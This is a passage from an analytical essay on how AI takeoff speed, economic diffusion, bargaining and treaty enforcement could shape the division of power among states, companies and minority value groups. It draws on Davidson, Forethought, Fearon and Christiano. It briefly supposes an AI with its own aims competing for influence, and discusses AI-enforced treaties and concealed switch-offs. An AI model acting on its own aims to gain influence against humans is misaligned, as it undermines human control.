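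The last objection is that the first bloc sets a precedent. If 100 people each control an equal part of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. If a bare majority excludes the rest each time, the bloc shrinks from 51 to 26, 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson suggests that people might join anyway, either by accepting the risk, as coup organisers do, or by using AI to commit credibly to never splitting again. He finds two other reasons more persuasive. A shared ideology such as democracy might unite the bloc against outsiders without giving any part of it a reason to exclude another. And if the bloc is a single country, its government can stop 51 per cent of the economy from breaking away from the other 49. One reader of his essay doubted that governments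 would remain strong enough, because a government's power over its richest citizens comes partly from the rest of the population, which might own very little by then.

Davidson deliberately leaves military force out of his model, which matters because a country can be far poorer than its rivals and still be very hard to coerce. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, but Russia has nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers the view that a decisive advantage would require a lead large enough to undermine other countries' nuclear deterrence. Until the leading country had such a lead, a country it had outgrown could keep its territory and values while its share of everything new fell towards zero.

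### Whether discoveries would still spread

Kokotajlo thinks Davidson overestimates diffusion. His argument extends his 2019 claim that faster research would not bring equally fast leaks. If AI made one country progress at 100 times the normal speed, foreign engineers would still need months or years to reverse-engineer its latest product, which would be obsolete by then. Spying would also become harder, because once AI systems did all the research, foreign agents could not recruit a human employee who knew the important secrets. He also expects a developer that is further into takeoff to be much harder to hack. He believes even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps only months, and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

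Davidson replied that the copiers would have AI too. If AI makes inventing 100 times faster, it should speed up copying at least as much, because a copier starts with a finished product and other clues. He also thinks companies reveal more by selling and publishing than spies steal.

Kokotajlo and Davidson had been imagining different situations. Kokotajlo agreed that diffusion might be almost 100 times faster if Germany, France and Brazil each had its own superintelligent AI, but he was thinking of months or years in which only one country had it. Davidson accepted that in a very fast takeoff a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster, and that copying could then be too slow. But he expects improvements in AI software to run out at some point, after which other countries would get AI about as good as the leader's. If industry still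 had many years of expansion ahead, they could use those years to catch up. Kokotajlo expects industry to expand while AI software is still improving, so the leader would already have most of the useful industry by the time the others had comparable AI.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that progresses at speed *a* + *δG*, where *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is the capability gap between it and the leader, and *δ* is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader moves at a steady speed *v* > *a*, the gap settles at (*v* − *a*)/*δ*. Halving the rate of diffusion therefore doubles the eventual gap. While diffusion continues, the gap can grow forever only if the leader keeps accelerating.

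Gan considers a follower that is six months behind the leader and would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up takes longer than the original lag because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. In the simplest version of the model, these two figures imply that diffusion supplies about 80 per cent of the follower's initial progress. If diffusion ended, the follower would slow to about a fifth of its former speed and would need about 29 months to catch up with a stationary leader. A leader that kept moving would pull away. Gan took the two figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the 80 per cent is illustrative. Still, it suggests that a follower could seem to keep pace while depending mostly on access to the leader's work.

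Theft might keep that access open even if the leader stopped selling. *Against racing to AGI* points out that rivals could steal the weights of the leader's model, the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves. A huge lead is unlikely if a developer cannot protect its weights from a well-resourced state that has the skill to use and improve them. Kokotajlo's view that AI would improve the leader's defences more than its rivals' attacks is plausible, but only for a leader that is already well ahead. Early in a gradual takeoff, theft could prevent that lead from forming.

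Secrecy might also slow the leader down. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models AI developers whose improvements help them make further improvements. He compares two groups of three laboratories, a closed group that shares little and an open group that shares a lot. The gaps between the closed laboratories widen because small differences in how well each improves itself accumulate. No laboratory in the open group could sustain accelerating progress alone, but together they can. They take about 2.8 years to get from his illustrative threshold for AGI to his threshold for superintelligence, while the first closed laboratory to get there takes about 6.1 years. Burtsev chose the settings to show how the mechanism works, so these times are not forecasts. But if he is right about the mechanism, sharing could produce a faster takeoff with more powers in it.

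### Whether one company could do it

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating AI research first and then buying most of the world's AI chips. The monopoly would give it nearly all the world's cognitive labour, but it would still have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and robots, before anyone else built equally good AI.

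He assumes the company has $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months to grow it, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubles every month, it grows 2^9 = 512 times, to $512 trillion, which is more than the rest of the world has. If doubling takes a year, the company has only about $1.7 trillion after nine months.

Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, so he thought the company would probably fail. *The Industrial Explosion* gives the same figure for fully automated robot factories that use present-day physical technology. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) uses data on American industry and also finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster* allows for effects such as cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and reaches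 a central estimate of four to eight months for the doubling time. At those rates the company would have between $2 trillion and $5 trillion after nine months, about 1 per cent of what everyone else has. It would need roughly three to six years to reach $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world built nothing meanwhile.

Robot production today grows more slowly still. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* puts its average doubling time at about three years. New factories take time to build, and a shortage of high-precision gears limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, which is still about 30 times current output.

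Davidson later revised his conclusion, after a reader asked why he had counted time from AGI. He now thinks the count should start at the end of the software intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves its own software. By then the company would have much better AI and more experience with robots, so its capital might double faster. The doublings could also speed up, in which case the first could take more than two months. Davidson therefore finds the scenario more plausible than before, though he would still bet against it. In the discussion he suggested a lead of about six months and $250 billion of capital as more likely starting conditions. A company in that position would need its capital to double about every 17 days on average.

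Diffusion would be less of a problem for a company than for a country, because the company's managers could refuse any sale that helped a competitor. But the company would have to operate inside a country whose government could see it building enough industry to threaten the state. Davidson's scenario requires that government not to intervene, which seems at least as hard to arrange as the monthly doublings.

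### If growth does not accelerate

Most economists reject the assumption behind Davidson's model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5 per cent a year. Even in a scenario where, by 2030, AI outperforms all software engineers and robots can do nearly all industrial tasks, the median forecast was only 3.5 per cent. The economists' 80 per cent ranges for 2050 in that scenario ran from 1 to 7 per cent. The median forecast among employees of AI companies was also 2.5 per cent.

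The economists' reasons included the decades businesses took to benefit from electricity and personal computers, and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. Some expected ageing populations, trade wars and political instability to cancel part of the gain. Some also pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained growth above 10 per cent.

If they are right, even a large advantage in AI changes the balance slowly. If a bloc starts with 60 per cent of output and grows at 3.5 per cent a year while the rest grows at 2.5 per cent, its share rises to about 66 per cent after 25 years.

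The theoretical reason for expecting slow growth is that production has "weak links", steps that hold back everything else. Suppose making a product takes ten steps of one hour each. If AI makes nine of them instantaneous, the product still takes an hour, so output rises at most tenfold. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) discusses a paper by the economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti that uses this idea. They suggest that output might be 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

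This argument is strong for a partly automated economy, but it applies much less to the one Davidson describes, in which machines do all ten steps. MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, estimate that AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour. They expect this to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Events since the survey suggest that some cognitive steps are being automated quickly. By August 2026, according to Binder, AI had begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Physical work has changed much less, so these growth models depend heavily on how soon robots can do the remaining manual steps, including those needed to build more robots.

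### Inside or outside the growing bloc

Davidson's model implies that, for a minority value system, which bloc it belongs to matters more than its size. Suppose one group owns 5 per cent of the larger bloc in the earlier example and another owns 5 per cent of the smaller. At the start they have 3 per cent and 2 per cent of world output. By year 99 they have 4.9 per cent and 0.1 per cent, although neither has done anything differently. The second group's absolute output has almost tripled, which may be enough if its values are satiable. But if its values are linear, and resources are later divided according to economic strength, it has lost nearly all of its share.

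A minority may find it hard to know which bloc to belong to. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have an advantage in expanding industry. Such a state could lose the race to AGI but win industrial dominance. A minority that had relied on the leading AI developer for protection would then be in the smaller bloc.

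Being in the larger bloc would not guarantee a group its 5 per cent either. To block diffusion, a government has to control what its own companies sell, to whom and on what terms. A government with that much control over the economy could also take property from groups it disliked. After the bloc had outgrown its rivals, a majority inside it might decide to exclude some of the other members. The smallest groups would have most reason to fear this, and they would no longer have foreign partners strong enough to help them.

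If diffusion continues, groups in both blocs are much safer. The smaller bloc can go on copying, so it keeps close to its original share, and the larger bloc still has reasons to trade with it. A minority that got poor terms from one bloc could look for better terms from the other. It might have to act quickly, though, because in Burtsev's model the sharing that keeps several powers in the race also shortens the race.

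## Bargaining models of deals made before and after power settles

A minority that cannot tell which bloc will win could try to settle its share in advance. Such a deal works like insurance. Two neighbours can promise to cover each other's fire losses while both houses are standing, but after one burns down, the owner of the other has no reason to sign.

### What uncertainty about the winner is worth

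Suppose two powers expect one of them to end up with everything, and each values a share x of future resources at √x. The whole is then worth 1 and half is worth about 0.71, so the first half adds more value than the second. If each power is equally likely to win, gambling on victory has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 for each. Both therefore prefer an equal split, which is worth 0.71 to each.

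At other odds, a side with probability q of winning values the gamble at q, so it prefers any guaranteed share above q² to the gamble, and its rival prefers any guaranteed share above (1 − q)².

| Weaker side's chance of winning everything | Smallest share it would accept | Largest share the stronger side would give it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 20% | 4% | 36% |
| 10% | 1% | 19% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1.99% |
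| 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the weaker side has a 10 per cent chance of winning, both sides gain from any deal that gives it between 1 and 19 per cent. Where they end up in that range depends on how well each bargains. Once the weaker side has no chance, the stronger side expects to get everything and has no reason to give anything away.

This gain disappears when both sides have linear values. A weaker side with a 10 per cent chance of winning would accept no less than 10 per cent, and its rival would accept no less than 90. They could agree on exactly those shares, but neither would be better off than if it gambled.

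There is again some room for a deal if fighting is destructive. If a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, the two linear gambles are worth only 8 and 72 per cent, and a peaceful settlement leaves the other 20 per cent to bargain over. There is also room if only one side is linear. A linear minority with a 10 per cent chance of winning could get between 10 and 19 per cent from a rival with square-root values, because that rival would give up some of its expected share to avoid the risk.

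More powers would create more room for a deal. If ten equal powers each have a 10 per cent chance of winning everything and value resources by their square root, each would settle for a guaranteed 1 per cent of resources. Together they need only 10 per cent, which leaves 90 per cent to divide, compared with 50 per cent with two equal powers. But ten parties take longer to agree, any of them can hold out for better terms, and nine of them might make a deal that excludes the tenth.

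### Why waiting makes a deal worse

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this reasoning to the United States and China. In its example, each country controls 10 units of resources today. Whichever gains a decisive strategic advantage will control 10,000, and the other will fall to 1. Both value resources by order of magnitude, so 10,000 units are worth 4 to them, 100 are worth 2 and 1 is worth nothing. If each country has an even chance of winning, the race is worth 2 to it, the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give it 5,000.

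The two countries need only 200 units between them to prefer a deal, so 98 per cent of the total is surplus. If one country has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the surplus falls to about 60 per cent. With a 95 per cent chance it falls to 37 per cent, and with a 99 per cent chance to 9 per cent. Both countries prefer an equal split to the race until one of them has about a 92 per cent chance of winning.

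That last figure depends heavily on how cautious the two governments are. If each values a share of the future at the square root of its size, a country with a 90 per cent chance of winning everything would refuse any share below 81 per cent. Nobody knows how real leaders would value a share of other star systems, so the general pattern is more reliable than the numbers.

The essay also argues that we should expect the surplus to shrink, whatever the starting odds. If both sides are rational, their best estimate of tomorrow's odds is today's odds, since otherwise they would already have changed their minds. News can still move the odds towards even or towards certainty, but a move towards certainty shrinks the surplus by more than an equally large move towards even odds increases it.

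In the earlier square-root example, suppose the weaker side has a 20 per cent chance of winning and any deal gives each side a share equal to its chance, which is the middle of the acceptable range. A deal today is worth √0.2 = 0.45 to the weaker side and √0.8 = 0.89 to the stronger. If they waited a year, they would learn either that the odds are even (probability 40 per cent) or that the weaker side cannot win (60 per cent). Waiting is worth 0.4 × 0.71 = 0.28 to the weaker side and 0.4 × 0.71 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.88 to the stronger.

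Both sides lose by waiting, but the stronger side loses so little that slight overconfidence would be enough to make it wait. Forethought's essay suggests that the weaker side could offer the stronger side better terms for signing early. This is sound but unpleasant advice for a minority, because it means conceding more to a party that is already ahead.

In an abrupt takeoff, one side's chance of winning might go from even to nearly certain within weeks, so the parties would have to make their deal before it began. A gradual takeoff offers many more chances to negotiate, but the later ones are worth less on average because the parties can see who is winning.

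### Bets on how large or how important the future will be

Two parties can also trade when neither expects to dominate the other. In one of the essay's examples, Annie and Bob will each own half of future resources, but the total is equally likely to be 200 units or 20. Annie's values are linear, while Bob cares about orders of magnitude. He agrees to pay her 30 units if the total is large, and she agrees to pay him 8 if it is small. Her average holding rises from 55 units to 66 while his falls to 44, but he still prefers the deal because his worst outcome improves from 10 units to 18.

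This lets linear minorities increase their expected share by accepting risks that others want to avoid. But Annie has only 2 units left if the future turns out small.

People could also bet on moral questions. Ava and Ben both give a 10 per cent probability to a discovery that would make resources 100 times as valuable by Ava's standards, such as a convincing case for total utilitarianism. Without a bet, each will own 50 units whether or not the discovery happens. Ben agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if it happens, in return for 6 of hers if it doesn't. The good Ava expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040 on her own scale, and Ben's expected holding also rises slightly. They might ask an AI system that both trust to decide whether the discovery has happened.

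If Ava can trade only with Ben, she can at most double what she will own in the unlikely but important case. In a large market where few people share her view, she could multiply it by up to ten, because she gets about nine units in that case for each unit she gives up in the likely one. A small value system would therefore have much less of this leverage in a world divided between two great powers than in a world with millions of independent owners.

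Whether people can make such bets depends on how governments hand out new resources. If governments auction rights to stars, people can stake the money they have today and use their winnings to bid. If they give every citizen an equal claim, today's wealth may soon be a tiny part of the total, and people would have to stake income they do not yet have, a kind of promise that common-law courts generally refuse to enforce. If nobody may sell the claims, people could trade only their political influence.

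### Other opportunities that close early

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, written for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against leaving such questions until superintelligent AI can help, because they think some opportunities will be gone by then. For example, the United States and China could each promise now to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if they win the race to superintelligence. A guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources is worth more to either country than a 20 per cent chance of everything. (If value rises with the square root of a country's share, the guarantee is worth 0.45 and the gamble 0.20.) Once superintelligence exists, the winner no longer has this reason to share.

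They make the same argument about power within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could take control, those people will have more reason and more power to resist any restriction.

Negotiations also take time, and AI may not speed them up. Creating treaties and institutions can take years, and so can replacing a head of government or a chief executive. If takeoff lasts six months, the people in office at the start will probably still be in office at the end. Rules set early can also last. For example, international law on autonomous weapons is still taking shape, and states may later build their drone armies within whatever limits it sets.

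The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) argues for slowing down instead. Developers in an arms race have to build whatever can win, even if it is worse than what they want and ignores what everyone else wants. With more time, they could compromise on what the AI should do, which would benefit all of them on average. This fits with the argument for early deals if the delay comes before anyone has a clear lead. If a pause begins after one developer has pulled far ahead, the others have time to negotiate but little bargaining power.

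### Promises that a stronger power would break

A deal made before power settles has to hold even after one side no longer needs it. Threats of sanctions or a bad reputation do little to deter a power that would dominate everyone who might punish it.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explains how this problem can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid. A rising state would like to promise a declining one that it will not exploit its future strength, but nothing will hold it to that promise later. The declining state knows this and may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. It fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect the rival to attack.

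Fearon's example is July 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid an attack, but a stronger Russia would have had good reason to push harder there, so the promise would have been pointless. Fearon thinks this worry made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though he does not think it caused the First World War by itself.

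Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for when such bargaining fails. Let M₁(t) be what the rising side can secure by fighting at time t, and M₂(t) what the declining side can secure. B is the value of everything they could divide, now and in the future, and δ is how much they value something next period compared with having it now. Bargaining breaks down if

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

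If the rising side's power grows in one period by more than the two sides would together save by not fighting, the rising side cannot credibly promise enough to keep its rival from attacking.

Suppose a country has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today but will have only a 10 per cent chance after its rival's AI takeoff. A war would destroy a fifth of everything, and both countries value each year 5 per cent less than the year before. If the whole future is worth 1, the declining country can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from fighting now. The rising country can expect 0.32 from fighting now and 0.72 from fighting after takeoff.

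If takeoff lasts one year, the left side of Powell's condition is 0.95 × 0.72 − 0.32 = 0.36 and the right side is 0.2, so the declining country attacks. If the same shift happens steadily over ten years, the left side is about 0.02 in the first year and stays below 0.2 throughout. The rising country can then avoid war by letting its rival have most of the benefits during those ten years. At this discount rate, those years make up about 40 per cent of the value of the whole future.

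But the pace has to be steady. If most of the shift came in the tenth year, the declining country would attack in the ninth. So a takeoff that is gradual on average but ends abruptly would be dangerous.

A gradual shift also helps much less if the parties are patient. To a group that cares as much about the distant future as about the present, ten years of wealth matter very little compared with billions of years of access to galaxies. Such a group would prefer to fight at either speed, because it could secure 48 per cent now but could expect only 28 per cent after the shift. Slow change therefore makes peace easier among governments that want things soon, but may not do so among value systems with linear, long-term aims.

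Those groups would need something lasting. Fearon notes that a rising state can reduce the danger by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals take compensating gains. For a leading AI power, the equivalent might be handing over chips or models while the others can still use them to keep up.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses Fearon's theory to argue that war is a significant risk before any state develops superintelligence, and that the commitment problem is a more serious cause than uncertainty about each side's strength. But the theory assumes that the declining side can fight. A religious minority or a small charity cannot launch a preventive war, so it loses if the winner breaks its promise.

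A promise can be safer when there are more than two powers. If one of five equal powers breaks an agreement, the other four can act together against it. This protection lasts only until one power becomes stronger than all the others combined, which might happen if growth accelerates.

### Passing threats and standing threats

Groups inside a country can sometimes do better than going to war by using a moment of strength to demand a permanent say in government. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, use this idea to explain why rich elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave poorer people the vote, even though the elites expected higher taxes as a result.

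In their model, the elite sets taxes, and in each period there is a probability q that the poor can threaten a revolution. When they can, the elite can either redistribute some money or extend the vote, after which the poor majority sets taxes. If the elite only redistributes money, the payments stop as soon as the threat passes.

Suppose the elite can pay the poor at most 10 units a year and pays only in years when they threaten to revolt. The poor would rather revolt than accept an average of less than 4. If the threat is present in eight years out of ten, the payments can average 8, so the poor have reason to wait. If it is present in only one year out of ten, the payments can average only about 1, and the poor will revolt unless they get the vote. The elite can therefore keep the old regime through repeated concessions when the threat is frequent, but needs lasting institutions to prevent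 a revolt when it is rare.

Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain a difference between Britain and Germany. Britain had no strong socialist party but had outbreaks of serious unrest, including riots in the years before the Reform Act of 1832. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform, said his principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Parliament extended the vote again in 1867, a year after riots in Hyde Park, and again in 1884.

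Germany had the largest and best-organised labour movement in Europe. Bismarck's government responded by creating a welfare state rather than giving parliament real power. Adult men could vote after 1870, but landlords controlled rural voting and parliament could not appoint ministers. Full democracy came in 1919, after military defeat had brought Germany close to revolution.

Wider evidence supports part of this theory. *Workers of the World, Unite!* examines European countries from 1820 to 1938, using revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure the threat at home, and finds strong support for the view that such threats led to voting reform. It doesn't directly test whether rare threats bring the vote and frequent ones bring welfare payments. The contrast between Britain and Germany is suggestive, but the two countries differed in many other ways. Acemoglu and Robinson also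 posted a correction to their paper, *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018), which is another reason to be cautious about the exact result.

They attribute votes for women in Britain mainly to changed social values rather than threats, since the reform did not redistribute much from rich to poor. A minority may therefore get what it wants by persuasion if granting its wishes takes little from others.

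Powell shows that his condition also covers this model. In both cases, a group with temporary strength cannot rely on promises about what will happen after it loses that strength. The vote solves the problem because it changes who makes the later decisions.

People who expect AI to replace their labour would do better to ask for something permanent while others still need their work, because annual payments would last only as long as their leverage. In a slow transition where many powers continue to need one another, repeated payments could be a reasonable substitute, because each party will soon be able to make demands again.

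But Acemoglu and Robinson assume that an elite cannot take the vote back, though their own account of France describes an elite doing so. Universal male suffrage arrived in 1849, the government removed 2.8 million men from the electorate in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power in 1851. French democracy returned partly because of another crisis. If AI permanently removed the possibility of unrest, there might be no later crisis to restore a lost right. The vote would then protect people only if something else, such as the design of the army's AI systems, prevented the government from ignoring it.

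### Treaties that AI enforces

AI makes promises easier to break, but it could also make them binding. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in their Forethought paper on the intelligence explosion, suggest that two countries could build a treaty into their automated armies and let each other check that it is there. The countries could also build separate "treaty bots" to enforce it. The essay on early deals examines several versions of this idea.

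In one version, both powers grow in step, watch each other closely, and retaliate if the other grows too fast. This resembles Cold War nuclear treaties, which relied on satellites and inspections. The arrangement works only if no single breach can be decisive, so the two powers might deliberately leave themselves vulnerable, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missile defences. An abrupt takeoff could defeat it, because one power might gain a decisive advantage between inspections.

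A second approach is to give AI systems authority to punish a breach even when their own government would prefer to ignore it. Each country could also install systems that would damage its own capabilities if it broke the deal. But the other country has to know what these systems will do, and a government could show inspectors a system that appears to enforce the deal while secretly keeping the ability to switch it off.

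The two powers could instead jointly build an army with AI commanders whose only task is to uphold the treaty. Human commanders would be obvious targets for bribery or capture, but the builders could in principle make the AI hard to tamper with and easy for both sides to examine. The essay concludes that a binding deal between great powers is uncertain but more likely possible than not. That seems optimistic if takeoff is abrupt, because governments would have to trust untested machines with everything they own. It seems more plausible if they have years to try smaller agreements first.

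A treaty can also cover a limited period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But if two powers know they will renegotiate in 20 years, each has a reason to race for a stronger position before then. If one pulls ahead, the new terms will reflect its strength, and the other will lose much of the insurance it wanted.

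Permanent terms avoid this, but MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that AI could keep an agreement in force indefinitely, even if both parties came to regret it. Reliable enforcement can therefore end later bargaining as completely as conquest would. People who sign early may also not understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

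Forethought's essay on early deals proposes some protections. A law might forbid anyone to commit more than, say, 10 per cent of their future claims. The parties might also agree that a later, wiser AI can cancel a deal if it finds that someone's reasoning was badly mistaken when they signed. The AI would have to distinguish such a mistake from ordinary regret at losing a bet, because otherwise everyone who lost would ask it to cancel their deal.

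### Merging goals instead of dividing territory

Two powers might avoid the problem of broken promises by ceasing to be separate parties. They could gradually merge important functions, as members of the European Union did with trade policy and, in many cases, currency, until neither could manage alone. With AI, they could go further and build one system that pursues both sets of goals, weighted by each side's power at the time of the merger.

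Under the simplest formula, the AI would maximise w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, where U₁ and U₂ measure how well the future satisfies each side, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that people who maximise expected value, and do not know which position in society they will occupy, would unanimously choose an arrangement that maximises a weighted sum of this kind. The essay on early deals compares these people to powers that do not yet know who will win.

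However, a side's share of resources can differ from its weight. If both sides have square-root values and the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the AI gives the weaker side only about 1.2 per cent of resources, barely more than the 1 per cent it would accept instead of a 10 per cent chance of everything. The weaker side would need a weight of 0.25 to get 10 per cent of resources. If both sides have linear values and want the same resources for different purposes, the AI gives everything to the side with the larger weight, even if the weights are 0.51 and 0.49. Sides with linear values would therefore have to write minimum shares into the merger.

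Merging AIs has a clear advantage over dividing territory with a border, because a merged AI can look for uses of resources that satisfy both sides at once. It could therefore carry out every worthwhile moral trade without further negotiation. The number of powers would also be a poor guide to what minorities receive, since a single AI built from ten value systems might treat all ten better than three independent powers with one shared ideology would.

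The date of the merger would matter as much as the formula. If the parties merged while the odds were still even, they would probably agree on similar weights. After an abrupt takeoff, the leader would have no reason to give the others any weight. Several parties might survive a slow takeoff and merge on terms favorable to one another, leaving out everyone who had already lost leverage.

### How threats could spoil the gains

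Trade makes both parties better off, but extortion doesn't. In *Convergence and Compromise*, from Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. If he agrees, he loses the resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. By Bob's values, both outcomes are worse than if Alice had never existed.

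A few such threats could do great damage. Suppose a group believes that using a unit of resources to cause suffering is 100 times as bad as using it well is good. If people use 1 per cent of resources to carry out threats, then by that group's standards the harm outweighs all the good that the other 99 per cent could do. Such a group could consider a future with many powers and plenty of trade worse than an empty one.

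Threats also shift resources towards people who are willing to make them. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a reckless group can credibly threaten to release a biological weapon, while a government that cares about its citizens cannot. Groups with better values may be less inclined to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own even if nobody carries out a threat.

The technology that enforces treaties would also make extortion easier. An AI that is certain to retaliate after a broken promise could be just as certain to punish anyone who refuses a demand. The number of pairs of powers that could come into conflict rises quickly with the number of powers, from one pair among two powers to 45 among ten. A single ruler would have no equal who could extort it, but would be free to threaten everyone else.

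Rival powers could agree to ban extortion and have their treaty AI enforce the ban. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that all of them would accept the ban or that it would last, since those who expect to gain from threats have a reason to refuse. They would be less likely to refuse before they knew who could threaten whom, which is another reason to negotiate early. Once this is known, groups that care most about preventing suffering would have to bargain with people who know exactly what those groups fear.

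## Economic models of a gradual transition with many powers

Negotiating early matters less if later opportunities will be just as good. Optimists about a slow transition expect several powers to survive and markets to keep working, so that a group with few resources can keep them, add to them and trade them as it learns what it wants. Christiano gives a reason to think a group could keep its initial share, and the economist Philip Trammell gives a reason to think a patient group could increase it.

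### Keeping a share by copying

Suppose humans control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an AI with its own aims controls the other 1 per cent. The AI finds the best possible way to gain influence. If the humans split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, every group can use the same strategy. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much as the AI, so humans keep 99 per cent on average.

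This argument needs the premise in Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) that for every strategy the AI could use, there is "an analogous strategy that a similarly-sized group of humans can use" to gain similar influence. The name comes from a game theory proof that the second player in noughts and crosses cannot have a sure way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method.

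Christiano focuses on flexible influence, meaning influence that is useful for many purposes. A religious community could invest in chips and power stations like everyone else, and decide fifty years later what to use them for. In this respect, a slow transition gives people time to think without falling behind others.

But it does not give them another chance to improve their share. If every group copies the best strategy, a group that starts with 1 per cent ends with 1 per cent. It can still trade what it has for things it values more, as in the galaxies bargain, but the others will copy any method it finds for getting ahead. The initial distribution of wealth would therefore determine the final shares.

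The symmetry also protects large groups better than small ones. If a hundred groups are equally matched, ninety-nine of them can combine against the last, for example by refusing to recognise its property. The last group cannot copy that strategy because it has no allies. When groups compete over a fixed total, such a minority can count on at most 1 per cent, and it may get less.

### Increasing a share by waiting

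Patience could help a small group do better than this. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models funders who care about the same cause but differ in how patient they are. In the simplest cases, the impatient funders do all the early spending while the patient ones invest everything and spend later. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) finds that the relative gain from waiting rises without limit as the patient funder's starting share falls towards zero. Compound growth makes long waits look attractive. According to 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do far more good*, $1,000 that earns 5 per cent a year becomes about $17 million after 200 years.

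Suppose a group owns 1 per cent of the world's wealth and reinvests more than others do, so the annual growth rate of its wealth is higher than theirs by *g*. The ratio of its wealth to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and must rise 99-fold before the group owns half. With continuous growth, that takes ln(99)/*g* years, or about 4.6/*g*.

| Years of waiting | Share if the group grows 1 point faster | Share if it grows 10 points faster |
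|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 30 | 1.3% | 17% |
| 46 | 1.6% | 50% |
| 100 | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| 460 | 50% | almost 100% |

Over a transition of ten or even thirty years, an advantage of one percentage point in annual wealth growth is far too small to matter. An advantage of ten points could matter a great deal, and rapid growth might make one possible. If everyone earns the same return and the patient group reinvests all of it, the group's advantage equals the part of the return that the others spend. If the others spend a tenth of it, the advantage is one point when capital earns 10 per cent a year and ten points when it earns 100 per cent.

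But faster growth does not reduce how much growth the group has to wait for. In both cases, everyone else's wealth doubles about 60 times before the patient group owns half, growing by a factor of about 10^18. The Sun's entire power output is only about 2 × 10^13 times what humanity uses now, so the economy might run into physical limits first. If the others spend half their income, their wealth doubles fewer than seven times before the group owns half. Patience is therefore a good strategy for a minority only when the others save a much smaller share of their income than it does.

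Moorhouse and MacAskill, writing for Forethought, point out that decisions made soon might leave no time for patient values to win in this way, but suggest that trade could work much faster. Someone who discounts the future by 5 per cent a year values a star she can use in a century at less than a hundredth of one she can use today. A patient group could quickly agree to give her something now in return for claims to many stars a century from now. The group would then depend on her heirs to honour the agreement, which brings back the commitment problem.

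All these calculations rely on the very large assumption that property rights hold for as long as the group waits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that economic debates about AI often leave their key assumptions unstated. With a one-point advantage, the group would take about 350 years to own a quarter of the world, so governments would have plenty of time to notice. They could tax it, seize its assets or forbid the strategy. American law already requires foundations to spend 5 per cent of their assets each year. Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggest a minimum spending rate for individuals as one way to stop heavy savers from outgrowing everyone else.

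### Strategies that some groups cannot copy

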